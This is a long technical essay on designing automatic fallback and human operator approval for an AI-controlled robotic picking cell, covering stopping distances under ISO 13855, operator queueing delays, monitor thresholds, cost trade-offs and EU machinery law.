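People also step in late when they are not asked to act. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026), experts supervised AI controllers in simulation and could take over at any moment. Several times, the expert did not react in time. In other cases the expert saw a mistake developing but waited to see whether the controller would recover, and some experts took over too late to prevent a crash. Better AI may make supervisors slower, because waiting is reasonable for someone who has often seen the controller recover. Zhu and colleagues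 built that assumption into their method, so their work does not establish how strong the effect is.

Late interventions also make poor training data. If an expert supervising a self-driving car always brakes just before it hits a tree, the controller learns to avoid the tree but not to stay on the road. A factory that retrains its models on operators' corrections could have the same problem.

The picking cell avoids part of this problem because the arm stops before the comparator calls the operator. If the comparator misses an error, it sends no request, so a person would have to be watching the moving arm and react within a fraction of a second.

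### The distance the arm covers meanwhile

At 1.0 m/s, the picking cell's arm travels 0.2 m during the persistence time and another 0.2 m while braking, so it stops within 0.4 m of the point where the disagreement began. If it continued at full speed until the operator answered, it would travel 6 m. Such an arm can't reach that far in one direction, so it would finish the disputed movement and begin others before then.

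| Delay | Arm's travel from 1.0 m/s | Distance a person walks at 1.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 s: persistence time, then braking | 0.4 m | 0.96 m |
| 2 s: Plus One's fastest responses, arm still moving | 2 m | 3.2 m |
| 6 s: the attentive operator, arm still moving | 6 m | 9.6 m |

Faster operators would not solve the latency problem, because sending signals to and from them also takes time. Waymo's median one-way delay to its agents abroad is about 250 ms, so a round trip takes about 0.5 s. With the same delay, the arm at full speed would travel 0.5 m even if the operator reacted instantly, and it would still have to brake.

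The arm could creep forward while it waits, but it would have to move at less than 0.07 m/s to stay within the same 0.4 m for 6 s. Stopping is simpler and also works if the operator takes a minute.

The vehicle companies say they do not rely on remote staff to avoid collisions. Waymo's cars keep making their own decisions while they wait and resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. Interiano, writing for the self-driving truck company Aurora, says a truck must stay safe if nobody responds, for example by pulling off the freeway. Markey's office is less confident and argues that every millisecond counts when a vehicle in danger needs guidance. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous, and says no research or federal standard has established the equivalent limit for remote advice.

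Network delay is a reasonable concern, but the operator's response time is longer. Cutting the network delay from 250 to 100 ms would save little if a vehicle had to wait several seconds for a person's answer before it could avoid a collision. The vehicle, like the arm, needs a way to become safe without that answer.

### Safety distances under ISO 13855

Machine builders have a standard method for turning a delay into a distance. ISO 13855 specifies how far a light curtain, scanner or similar safeguard must be from the danger, so that the machine stops before a person gets there. The current edition dates from November 2024 and replaces the one from 2010. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives its basic formula:

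S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z

- S is the required separation distance, which must be at least 100 mm.
- K is the speed at which the person approaches, 1.6 m/s for walking and 2.0 m/s for a reaching arm or hand.
- T is the overall response time, from the moment the safeguard detects the person until the risk is down to the intended level. It includes the response of the safety devices, the stopping time and a tolerance.
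- D_DS is the distance a body part can move through or past the safeguard before triggering it.
- Z covers other allowances, such as measurement errors and brakes that weaken with use.

Suppose the picking cell's scanner and safety controller together respond in 0.2 s. With 0.4 s of braking, T is 0.6 s. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.96 m in that time, so the scanner must detect people at least that far from the danger, plus any allowances. If the safety controller had to wait 6 s for approval before stopping the arm, T would be 6.6 s and the distance would be 10.56 m, which is more floor than most factories could keep empty around one arm.

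Even 10.56 m would not be enough, because T has to cover slow responses as well as typical ones. A builder who measures T takes the highest of ten measurements. Brakes have a fairly predictable worst case, but an operator who has gone to fetch a colleague may take any length of time to answer, or never answer. No finite distance is safe if the robot waits for that answer before stopping.

The 2024 edition also has a calculation for a danger that itself moves. This matters when a scanner tracks the distance between a person and the moving arm. A fixed safeguard can instead use the edge of the whole area the arm can reach. Pilz gives the extra distance as

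S_M = v₀ × T − (d/2) × t_m² + (a/2) × t_r²

where v₀ is the starting speed, d the deceleration, t_m the braking time, a the possible acceleration and t_r the response time of the safety control system. The picking cell's arm is already at its speed limit, so a is zero. The formula then gives 1.0 × 0.6 − 1.25 × 0.4² = 0.4 m, which is the arm's own stopping travel. Adding this to the person's 0.96 m makes 1.36 m.

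Szabo and colleagues tested a similar calculation with a robot on a rail and a mannequin on a rolling platform. For a robot speed of 0.5 m/s and a person moving at 2.0 m/s, the required distance was 2.15 m, including 0.9 m for the person's size and uncertain position. The robot stopped in time at 0.5 and 1.0 m/s. At 2.0 m/s it was still moving when the mannequin reached the limit, possibly because of errors in the mannequin's measured position. Margins were tight at high speed even though stopping the robot required no human decision.

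The standard's assumptions exclude people who run, jump or fall, so a builder who expects someone to run into the cell needs a larger distance or a fence.

Operator approval can therefore follow a protective stop but cannot replace it. Once the arm has stopped, the operator's response time does not add to the stopping distance, so the operator can take as long to decide as the safe state lasts.

### One operator and 20 robots

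How long the safe state must last depends on how busy the operator is. Suppose one operator serves 20 robots and spends an average of 6 s on each request. The share of time for which the operator is busy is

u = robots × requests per robot per hour × 6 s / 3,600 s

If requests arrive at random and handling times vary randomly, the standard queueing result for the mean time from request to answer is

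mean answer time = 6 s / (1 − u)

At 20 requests per robot per hour, the operator is busy 67% of the time (u = 0.67) and an answer takes 18 s on average, including 12 s waiting for the operator to become free. At 27 requests, the operator is busy 90% of the time and the average rises to 60 s, so a 35% increase in requests more than triples the delay. At 30, requests arrive as fast as the operator can handle them, and the queue grows without limit.

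This load is plausible. In a sample of 60 robots, Plus One's supervisors intervened in 3.8 million of 250 million picks, or about 1.5%. Its chief executive says the robots have to manage at least 25 cycles a minute. A robot working steadily at that pace and needing help that often would send about 23 requests an hour. Twenty such robots would keep one person busy 76% of the time, and the mean answer time would be 25 s. Plus One reports much faster responses, so its supervisors presumably share the work or have quieter periods.

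The model assumes that:

- requests arrive independently, at a constant average rate
- handling times follow an exponential distribution, with many short ones and a few long ones
- the operator takes requests in order, never pauses and loses no time switching between robots
- robots that are waiting do not reduce the rate of new requests.

The last assumption is wrong for a fixed group of robots that stand still until they get an answer. A waiting robot sends no new requests, so the operator's workload drops. The table compares the simple model with one in which each robot sends requests only while it is working.

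| Requests per robot per hour of work | Mean answer, simple model | Mean answer, waiting robots send no requests |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 s | 14 s |
| 27 | 60 s | 19 s |
| 30 | no limit | 23 s |

The second model is more realistic for the picking cell, but overload is still harmful under it, because at 30 requests per hour of work, about three of the 20 robots are standing still at any moment. The simple model fits better when robots can do other jobs while they wait, because they keep sending requests.

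Variation in handling times also adds delay. If every request took exactly 6 s, the simple model's averages would fall from 18 to 12 s and from 60 to 33 s. A few difficult requests delay all the requests behind them, so the operator should pass them to a technician instead of working on them while other robots wait.

Sharing requests also helps. Two operators who jointly serve 40 robots have the same load per person as one operator with 20, but one can keep answering while the other handles a long request. In the simple model, this cuts the mean answer time from 18 s to about 11 s at 20 requests, and from 60 s to about 32 s at 27.

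The assumption that requests arrive independently is the one most likely to fail when it matters. If a delivery of oily castings reaches all 20 robots, or the lights go out, they may all request approval at once. If the operator takes 6 s per request, the last robot gets its answer after two minutes.

Some waits are also much longer than the average. In the simple model at 20 requests, 5% of answers take more than 54 s. Suction cups that can hold a casting for only 27 s would drop it before the answer arrived in 22% of cases. A robot must therefore be able to wait safely for much longer than the average, or put its load down before its safe holding time runs out.

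Nickerson and Skiena suggested a way to avoid some of the harm when one operator has to steer several vehicles through traffic circles, one at a time. If the vehicles can stop, each can wait outside the circle while the operator is busy with another. In the picking cell, the arm could stop in a clear place, not above a moving belt, and wait for the operator's decision on a doubtful casting before gripping it.

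### Approvals that arrive too late

Engineers call an approval stale if the scene changed while the operator was deciding. In the 6 s the operator takes to decide, another machine may put a pallet on the approved left-hand route around the post, and a casting on a belt moving at 0.5 m/s travels 3 m.

An expiry time makes the control system reject operator answers that are too old. May Mobility's vehicles already have controls that block expired commands. The clock should start when the camera takes the picture, not when the operator presses the button. Otherwise, an answer based on an old picture will count as new.

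A short expiry time can lengthen the queue when the operator is busy, because robots have to send their requests again if the answers arrive too late. Suppose answers expire 30 s after the robot takes the picture and sends the request. In the simple queue, 19% of answers would arrive too late with a mean response time of 18 s, and 61% with a mean of 60 s. If the robot instead takes a new picture when the operator opens the request, only the handling time counts towards the limit, and fewer than 1% of answers expire. Even then, 30 s is too long if parts keep moving, so the belt has to stop before the robot sends the request.

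A **fresh check before moving** catches changes that occur within the expiry time. Motional, Waymo and Zoox say their vehicles test a person's suggestion against current conditions before following it. In its letter, Waymo describes a car that waited to take a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. In the picking cell, the monitor would recalculate the clearance from a new scan and refuse the left-hand route if the scan showed the pallet.

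The check covers only what the monitor can measure. In the Austin case, a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus after a remote agent gave a wrong answer. Markey's office asks whether a slow connection gave the agent outdated information, which seems unlikely to be the main cause. According to NTSB, the agent was in Michigan, and Waymo's median one-way delay to its US centres is only about 150 ms. The bus also still had its stop arms out when the car drove past, so the answer was wrong about the current scene. A check for obstacles would not have helped because the lane was clear. Likewise, the monitor can detect a pallet in the arm's path but can't correct an operator who mistakes an oily casting for a dry one.

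**Moving slowly at first** limits the damage from whatever the check misses. Tesla allows its remote staff to drive a car directly only as a last resort. They must start from a standstill, and the car limits the speed to 10 mph. After an approval, the picking cell could move the first 20 cm at 0.25 m/s. If the models disagreed again, the arm would travel about 5 cm during the persistence time and just over 1 cm while braking, instead of 40 cm. The slow start adds less than 0.6 s, which is little after a 6 s wait. But it protects only the stretch it covers, so at the post the arm should stay slow until the casting has passed the post.

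## Choosing between automatic fallback and waiting for the operator

When the models in the picking cell disagree, the first response has to be automatic, because the arm can brake in 0.4 s and even an attentive operator needs about 6 s to answer. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) cites a study in which automation similarly handles failures in time-critical situations and a person handles most others. Once the arm has stopped, however, whether a person should decide how it gets back to work depends on how long the wait is and how serious a mistake would be.

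### How easily the arm should stop

The builder sets the automatic response in advance, mainly by choosing the comparator's threshold. Suppose the cell follows model A unless the comparator reports a disagreement. In a shift of 1,000 castings, A makes a mistake on 10, and B makes the same mistake on two of those. The other figures in the table are invented to show the typical pattern.

| Threshold | A's errors caught | Missed errors | False stops |
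|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s | 8 | 2 | 123 |
| 0.2 m/s | 7 | 3 | 43 |
| 0.3 m/s | 5 | 5 | 18 |
| 0.5 m/s | 2 | 8 | 5 |

No threshold catches the two shared errors. For the other eight, the best threshold depends on the costs of false stops and missed errors. If downtime costs $2 per second and automatic recovery takes 4 s, each false stop costs $8. Lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.2 m/s then adds 25 false stops and catches two more errors, at $100 per extra error caught. Lowering it again to 0.1 m/s adds 80 false stops and catches only one more error, at $640. If a missed error costs $300 on average, mostly for a scrapped casting and cleanup, 0.2 m/s is the best of the four settings.

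The best threshold also depends on how the arm resumes. If every stop meant waiting 18 s for an operator, a false stop would cost 36 dollars. Catching each of the two extra errors at 0.2 m/s would then cost 450 dollars, and 0.3 m/s would be the better choice.

*Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) expresses the same trade-off as the false-alarm rate plus a late-detection term, with a weight λ to balance them. Test runs can measure both terms, but someone who knows what stops and errors cost has to choose λ.

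Requiring a disagreement to persist works much like a second threshold. *VLA-FAIL* smooths its mismatch score, giving each new value a weight of only one tenth, because a model sometimes changes its plan in successful runs too. It needed this strong smoothing for good detection rates. At ten comparisons per second, however, a sudden, lasting mismatch would take 0.7 s to reach half its full effect on the score, and the picking cell's arm can travel 0.7 m in that time. *VLA-FAIL* therefore adds a second detector without smoothing, which measures how unusual the model's internal signals are compared with those from its training data.

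Real monitors can raise many false alarms. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* reports that Sentinel, which combines a fast check of successive plans with a slower vision-language model, detected 96% of failures and had a 14% false-alarm rate. At those rates, a monitor in the picking cell would catch nine or ten errors per shift and cause 139 false stops.

Whether acting on such alarms pays at all is a separate question, which Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, tested in simulation. They recorded 1,562 attempts by two VLA models and restarted the simulation from saved moments more than 128,000 times to compare continuing with intervening. If the response to an alarm is to stop and begin the task again, the highest false-alarm rate at which this pays is

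break-even rate = p/(1 − p) × d × S/K

where p is the share of attempts that fail, d the share of failures that trigger an alarm, S the running cost saved by stopping such a failure early, and K the extra cost of restarting an attempt that would have succeeded.

On the two main test sets, even a detector that recognised every failure immediately would break even at a false-alarm rate of only 2.0% to 3.3% of successful attempts. One real monitor, which measured how long the arm had gone without moving much, had a break-even rate of 1.0%. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues chose its threshold to give a rate of 5%, but the actual rate was 7.3%. Stopping every attempt at step 168 of 220 gave a better net result than using this monitor.

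These limits are strict partly because failed attempts in the simulation only ran out of time and broke nothing, while a reset took as long as ten typical successful attempts. In the picking cell, catching eight errors that cost 300 dollars each would save enough to pay for up to 292 false stops per shift. If each error cost only 20 dollars, the savings would pay for up to 12 false stops, or 1.2% of the good castings.

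### Workers who bypass safeguards

At a threshold of 0.2 m/s, the cell loses about three minutes per shift to the 43 false stops if recovery is automatic, and 13 minutes if it waits 18 s for an operator each time. Workers' reactions to the interruptions may matter more than the lost time.

DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* (February 2024) reports a survey of 839 people, mostly occupational safety professionals, who estimated how often workers disable safeguards in companies they know. On average, they estimated that safeguards are disabled on 27.2% of machines, including 10% where they are permanently disabled. When asked which tasks most often lead to this, 63.3% named troubleshooting and clearing faults. The accident rate was 36.8% in companies where managers tolerate the practice and 17.9% where they do not. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a news item on the same survey,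 puts injuries from manipulated safeguards in Germany at about 10,000 a year.

*Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) summarises an earlier German study that combined estimates from about 1,000 people with a closer look at about 200 machines. *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) reports that experts believed 14% of protective devices were permanently defeated and 23% temporarily. This total of 37% refers to devices and the newer 27.2% to machines, so the lower figure does not prove that the situation has improved.

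The full DGUV report explains why people keep defeating safeguards. About 43% of the reasons they gave concerned saving time or raising output. Defeating a safeguard took 12 minutes on average, and in 69% of cases where workers had done so for a particular task, they left the safeguard defeated during automatic operation. On a scale from 1 to 6, inspectors rated the resulting danger at 4.2 and the machines' operators rated it at 2.5.

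Both surveys rely largely on estimates, and neither covers AI comparators, but people would have the same motive to defeat one. A comparator may also be easier to defeat than a gate switch, because its threshold is a number in a settings menu. Someone annoyed by 43 false stops could double the threshold in seconds, and nobody looking at the cell would notice. False stops can also lead people to enter the cell for troubleshooting, the task for which workers most often disable safeguards. A very sensitive comparator could therefore make the cell more dangerous.

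The builder should restrict and log changes to the threshold, and a manager should treat a rising number of false stops as a fault to fix. The cell also needs a safe mode for troubleshooting. In the 2006 study, 30% to 40% of the machines that workers had manipulated for automatic or set-up mode offered no safe way to do the job otherwise.

### Why the injury limit comes first

Injuries can be given a price and added to the other costs, as *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) does for automated decisions in general. It adds together the cost of automation, the cost of human oversight and the expected harm, and the best level of automation is the one with the lowest total. This method is consistent, and it is the right one for scrapped castings.

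For injuries, this calculation gives results that few people would accept. Suppose skipping a check that the cell is empty saves 4 s on each of 50 stops per shift, worth a total of 400 dollars per shift. If the company values an injury at 1 million dollars, the calculation justifies skipping the check as long as this causes fewer than one injury in 2,500 shifts, or 20,000 hours. Performance level d allows at most one dangerous failure in 1 million hours, and many such failures injure nobody. The calculation would also justify more injuries whenever production became more valuable, although the workers at risk might get none of the extra profit.

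Every limit above zero also accepts some injuries to save money, but a standards committee or a risk assessment sets the limit in advance, without a manager counting the dollars lost during a particular stop. Using such a limit also avoids having to estimate the probability of a very rare accident accurately enough to multiply it by a price. The European machinery directive that DGUV quotes in the 2006 report likewise required manufacturers to aim to eliminate accident risks, even in foreseeable unusual situations.

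The builder first rejects every design that exceeds the injury limit, then compares the costs of the rest. Cost must never delay a stop that protects a person. If someone may have entered the cell, the arm must stay still until the full reset procedure is complete, however expensive the wait.

### When asking the operator pays

Once the arm is in a safe state, the choice is between recovering automatically and waiting for the operator. It depends on six quantities:

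- c is the cost of standing still per second.
- W is the mean wait for the operator's answer.
- R is the time that automatic recovery takes.
- L is the loss from a wrong restart, such as a casting that falls and wrecks a fixture. It includes no injuries.
- e is the chance of a wrong restart with the operator.
- f is the chance of a wrong restart without the operator.

Asking costs cW + eL on average, and automatic recovery costs cR + fL. Asking is therefore cheaper when

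c(W − R) < (f − e)L

The left side is the loss from the extra wait, and the right side is the loss that the operator prevents. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* uses the same kind of expected-value comparison to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The comparison requires the miss and false-alarm rates for both, the probability of a failure, and the losses and gains from each outcome.

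For the picking cell, suppose c is 2 dollars per second, W is 18 s, R is 4 s and L is 20,000 dollars. The extra 14 s of waiting costs 28 dollars, which is 0.14% of L. Asking the operator is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a wrong restart by more than 0.14 percentage points, which is equivalent to preventing more than about one wrong restart per 714 requests.

A builder would struggle to measure e and f directly. If f is 0.5% and e is 0.3%, a standard statistical test needs about 15,600 restarts of each kind to show the difference reliably, which would take more than 300 shifts for each kind at 50 requests per shift. The builder can more easily judge whether the operator could plausibly prevent one wrong restart in 714. That seems likely for an oily casting in a close-up image, but doubtful for two routes around a post that the monitor has already checked.

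The right value of c depends on how much production a wait stops. Two dollars per second is 7,200 dollars per hour, which is a lot for one arm but reasonable if the wait holds up a whole production line. If a stock of finished castings can supply the next machine for a minute, most waits cost almost nothing.

### A longer queue or a tired operator

The required benefit grows with the wait, as long as the other values stay the same.

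| Situation | Mean wait | Cost of the extra wait | Required reduction in wrong restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator free at the console | 6 s | $4 | 0.02 percentage points |
| 20 robots, 20 requests each per hour | 18 s | $28 | 0.14 percentage points |
| 20 robots, 27 requests each per hour | 60 s | $112 | 0.56 percentage points |
| A technician has to walk over | 300 s | $592 | 2.96 percentage points |

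The 60 s wait comes from the simple queue model. If waiting robots send no new requests, the mean wait at 27 requests is 19 s, and the required reduction is 0.15 percentage points.

Each request also delays the robots behind it. In the simple queue, one extra request adds 6 s/(1 − u)² of waiting in total, where u is the share of time the operator is busy. At 20 requests per hour, that is 54 s, of which 18 s is for the robot that asks and 36 s for the others. If delaying those robots also costs 2 dollars per second, asking pays for the factory as a whole only above 0.5 percentage points. Robots that count only their own wait will therefore ask too often.

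Fatigue reduces the benefit of waiting for the operator. Suppose f is 0.5% and a fresh operator has an e of 0.2%. Waiting then costs 28 dollars and prevents an average loss of 60 dollars. If e rises to 0.4% late in the shift, waiting prevents an average loss of only 20 dollars, so the cell should use the automatic fallback in such cases.

If an operator always accepts the system's first choice, e equals f and waiting gains nothing. An operator may do this because it is the best policy, even without fatigue or automation bias. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) gives an example in which a sensor reports that a milk container is empty and an operator decides whether to start cleaning it. Given the costs and probabilities in the example, the operator should always follow the alert, even when they suspect it is false. The paper's measure of the operator's responsibility is then zero,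 because the sensor alone determines the action.

Operators may also weigh costs differently from the company. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) allows for this by giving the person and the machine separate decision thresholds. An operator who is blamed for broken fixtures but not lost production will probably refuse many good movements. That lowers e, but the rule then has to include the cost of unnecessary refusals.

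*Practice Is Not Free* (Telrandhe and Sharma, 2026) reports a small test of when human help is worthwhile. A low-cost robot arm moved a cube into a tray and back for 51 minutes over five sessions. Under one rule, the arm called a person only when the cube was out of reach, while a second rule also had it ask for help after two failures in a row.

Asking the operator more often did not help. The arm succeeded in 79% of attempts under the first rule and 66% under the second, though the difference could be chance. Human time per success was 2.3 s under the first rule and 10.4 s under the second, but most of the 10.4 s was spent dealing with cubes knocked out of reach, including one repair that took 130 s. After a failed attempt to place the cube, the next attempt succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 60% for all placement attempts, so a failure did not indicate that the next attempt needed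 help.

Telrandhe and Sharma also replayed the recorded attempts with a rule much like the one above. If a second of human time was worth as much as a second of robot time, help had to raise the chance of success by about 17 percentage points to be worthwhile. The estimated gain did not exceed zero at any of the ten decision points, so under this rule the robot would never have asked for help. However, a failed attempt with a cube wastes only time. With 20,000 dollars at stake, a much smaller improvement would be worth the wait.

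### Robots that learn when to ask

A fixed rule uses averages, but the benefit of asking the operator varies from one disagreement to the next. In the help-request study by Jiang and colleagues, a four-legged robot learned to predict that benefit. In the trial with 20 people, it sent fewer alerts and explored more ground than it did with fixed rules.

Jiang and colleagues trained the model on 134 simulated missions. The model learned to use the robot's recent movements and a map of its surroundings to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much it would make after a person helped. These predictions play much the same role as f and e. A separate output determined whether to send an alert. Training rewarded an alert if the person's help led to progress, and penalized it if the help did not or if the robot freed itself without help.

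In simulation with novice helpers, the robot explored 217 m² with the trained model and 190 m² with fixed rules. A version of the model without the two predictions explored 199 m², so the predictions accounted for most of the gain. With expert helpers, the robot explored 232 m² with the trained model and 199 m² with fixed rules.

Jiang and colleagues also replayed 40 situations with and without human help. Help added an average of 7.7 m² of explored area (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 9.0 m²). A builder could do the same for the picking cell by storing model disagreements and simulating each one with both the operator's choice and automatic recovery. This would give better estimates than counting rare crashes on the factory floor.

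The simulated helpers answered immediately, so this part of the study left out waiting time. The penalty for an unnecessary alert was also fixed. In a factory, the penalty should rise with the number of robots already waiting, or the model will keep sending alerts when the operator is overloaded.

Another approach is to ask the operator only when the robot is likely to fail. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) measures how closely the current situation resembles the same stage of successful demonstrations, then uses runs with known outcomes to convert the result into a probability of success.

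In 300 simulated runs, the VLA model π0.5 succeeded 88.7% of the time without help. When an expert model took over briefly in the 10% of runs with the lowest confidence, success rose to 94.7%. Helping in a random 9% of runs gave only 89.7%. Helping in 30% of runs gave 92.0%, so more help was not clearly better, though the difference from helping in 10% was only eight successes. Huang and colleagues selected the runs after recording them in full, which a working robot cannot do, and the help came from a model rather than a human operator.

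VLAConf's probabilities were much less accurate on a real arm. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. VLAConf scored 0.053 for placing a cup, 0.155 for putting a toy duck into a cooker and 0.271 for folding a towel. Always predicting each task's actual success rate would have scored better on all three, at 0.038, 0.153 and 0.250. That comparison is slightly unfair because nobody knows the exact rate in advance, but it suggests such estimates are far too rough for a decision that depends on 0.14 percentage points. They may still help identify the most doubtful cases.

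### Four policies for the picking cell

Suppose the models in the cell disagree 50 times per shift. In 40 of these cases, they choose different routes and the monitor can check both. The chance of a wrong restart in these 40 cases is 0.02% with or without the operator. The other 10 cases involve doubtful grips on oily castings, where the chance of a wrong restart is 2% with automatic recovery and 0.5% with the operator. All four policies meet the injury limit.

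| Policy | Cost per shift, 18 s mean wait | Cost per shift, 60 s mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| Always stop and ask | $2,960 | $7,160 |
| Always recover automatically | $4,560 | $4,560 |
| Ask, but fall back further after 30 s | $2,810 | $4,130 |
| Ask only about doubtful grips | $1,840 | $2,680 |

**Always stopping and asking** is best in a new cell, when nobody knows how often automatic recovery goes wrong and one operator can give the cell full attention. The operator's answers also show which kinds of disagreement need a person. Later, the policy wastes time on 40 routes per shift that the monitor could have checked. With these figures, asking becomes more expensive than automatic recovery once the mean wait exceeds 34 s, and constant requests may lead the operator to approve everything.

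**Always recovering automatically** suits light, cheap parts and night shifts without an operator. Its success depends on the recovery movement and the model. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested a fixed routine in which the arm paused, put down anything it seemed to be holding, backed away and let the model try again. For one model, 33 of 66 failed runs contained a moment from which this routine would probably have succeeded, compared with 14 if the model just continued. For a deliberately weakened version on easier tasks, the routine did worse than continuing, with 41 such runs of 87 instead of 51. A builder should therefore test recovery again after retraining a model. Automatic recovery fails badly when the cause of the problem persists, such as a frozen camera, because the arm may repeat the same mistake until it reaches a retry limit.

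With a **time limit**, the arm waits up to 30 s for an answer, then takes 10 s to set the casting down on a reserved tray and starts on the next one. The table assumes that this is as safe as following the operator's answer, and it doesn't account for the queue getting shorter when robots stop waiting. The policy saves little time when the operator is quick, but a lot when the queue is long. It fails when the trays are full. About nine castings per shift end up on trays when the mean wait is 18 s, and about 30 when it is 60 s, so two or three trays need frequent emptying. If the grip is too doubtful to move the casting, the arm has to stay where it is.

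**Asking only about defined classes** is cheapest in both columns because it consults the operator only where the operator makes a difference. It also shortens the queue. If all 20 robots cut their requests from 20 to 4 per hour, the mean wait would fall from 18 to 7 s. But the advantage depends on a careful operator. If fatigue raises the operator's rate of wrong restarts on doubtful grips from 0.5% to 1.8%, the policy costs 4,440 dollars per shift at a mean wait of 18 s, almost as much as recovering automatically every time.

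Its other weakness is that the system has to recognise the class of each disagreement. An 18 s wait costs 28 dollars, and asking the operator about a doubtful grip prevents an average loss of 300 dollars. The cell should therefore ask whenever there is more than about a 9% chance that a disagreement concerns a doubtful grip, even if a harmless difference in route is much more likely. A disagreement that fits no defined class should also go to the operator, and a recognised camera fault should go directly to a technician.

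## What standards and law require of fallback and approval

European law requires the finished machine to be safe but lets the manufacturer decide whether the picking cell should recover by itself or wait for its operator. The manufacturer has to justify that choice in a risk assessment. Most of the technical detail is in standards, which are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them binding.

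| Text | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Machinery Directive 2006/42/EC | Binding, through national laws, until 19 January 2027 |
| Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 | Replaces the Directive on 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 14 (human oversight) | Applies to other high-risk AI from December 2027 at the earliest, but not directly to machinery |
| New AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation | The European Commission has to add them, to apply by 2 August 2028 |
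| ISO 10218:2025 | Voluntary, but a harmonised standard under the Directive |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 | Published guidance without requirements |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Third part at committee stage in April 2026 |

### Guidance for AI near safety functions

TR 5469, published as ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), comes closest to the picking cell's design. It is a technical report, so it gives advice that a machine can't formally pass or fail. It covers three uses of AI:

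- AI inside a safety function, such as a neural network that detects a person and stops the arm
- safety functions without AI that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, such as the picking cell's gate switch and speed limit
- AI as a tool for developing a safety function, for example to write part of the safety controller's code.

AI is hardest to justify inside a safety function. According to ISO/IEC, mature functional safety standards do not yet cover this use, and some forbid it. ISO/IEC TR 5469 classifies each use by the type of AI technology and by the AI's final impact on the system. Omron goes further and would keep AI out of safety functions altogether.

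TR 5469 also covers three kinds of architecture, each with a counterpart in the picking cell. The first, "detection mechanisms for switching", corresponds to a comparator or failure detector that triggers the backup controller. The second is a supervision function that keeps the system's behaviour within safe limits, as the monitor does when it rejects a path with no verified stop. The third, which covers redundancy, ensembles and diversity, corresponds to running two different models. ISO/IEC do not prescribe any one of these, so a builder needs more than TR 5469's mention of redundancy to justify a pair of models.

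TR 5469 defines a systematic failure as one with a definite cause that can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process or the way people use the system. If a VLA model grips oily castings badly because its training data included none, that is a systematic failure, and more reliable hardware won't fix it. TR 5469 also warns that if a model keeps learning in service, its behaviour gradually moves away from what engineers tested.

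Its successor, TS 22440, will be a technical specification, which can contain requirements. Its three parts cover requirements, guidance and examples. The examples are in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. The comment period for its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, and the catalogue entry lists no later step. A builder can use the draft for ideas, but its content may still change.

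### What harmonisation gives a manufacturer

A standard becomes harmonised when the European Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. If a manufacturer follows the standard, authorities then assume that the machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise (a "presumption of conformity"). Both parts of ISO 10218:2025 became harmonised under the Machinery Directive on 7 September 2026. IBF Solutions notes that a copyright dispute had put their harmonisation in doubt.

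The Directive expires 135 days after that date. TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains that there is no transition period in which both laws apply. Cells that reach the market up to and including 19 January 2027 must meet the Directive, and later ones must meet the Regulation.

The presumption of conformity may not carry over in full, because a standard supports that presumption only for the requirements it covers, and the Regulation adds new requirements. ISO 10218 will still be useful evidence. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base risk assessments on current technical standards until harmonised ones are available, and to consider the state of science and technology to limit liability.

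For the picking cell, the standard is most useful for familiar functions such as the gate stop and the speed limit. It is probably of little use for a comparator for two VLA models, which has no established design. However, the 2025 edition calls for a safety function for normal stops, which should bring the robot to rest without unintentionally releasing its load. If the comparator triggers this function, the stop can be safety-rated even though the comparator's decision is not.

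### The Machinery Regulation

Annex III of the Machinery Regulation contains the essential health and safety requirements. Several of its rules for control systems affect fallback and approval:

- Neither a fault in the control system nor a reasonably foreseeable human error may lead to a hazardous situation.
- The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.
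- The control system must be able to log interventions and new versions of the safety software, with the log available for five years after each software upload.

Machines with "self-evolving behaviour" that operate with varying levels of autonomy must also stay within their defined task and movement space, record data on safety-related decisions, and allow people to correct them at all times. Where relevant, they must tell operators what they are going to do and why. This last requirement is the closest thing in the Regulation to a rule for the picking cell's approval screen.

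The definitions in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) do not include "self-evolving behaviour". The term could mean only that a model keeps learning in the factory, or it could cover any behaviour that comes from machine learning, even if the model no longer changes. The picking cell's models stay fixed between retrainings, so they would count only on the broader reading.

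The choice of reading can determine who checks the machine. Annex I lists systems that perform safety functions through machine learning and whose behaviour is "fully or partially self-evolving". For these, the manufacturer must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to make these assessments. The notified body can examine a sample of the design, approve the manufacturer's quality system or verify an individual machine. The manufacturer alone assesses machinery outside Annex I, such as an ordinary robot cell.

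Four industry associations asked to delay the AI provisions by at least two years, partly because the provisions' meaning was unclear. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports that the European Trade Union Confederation objected, arguing that independent assessment is crucial when AI performs a safety function. The associations dropped the AI part of their request in 2026 without giving a reason, so the uncertainty remains.

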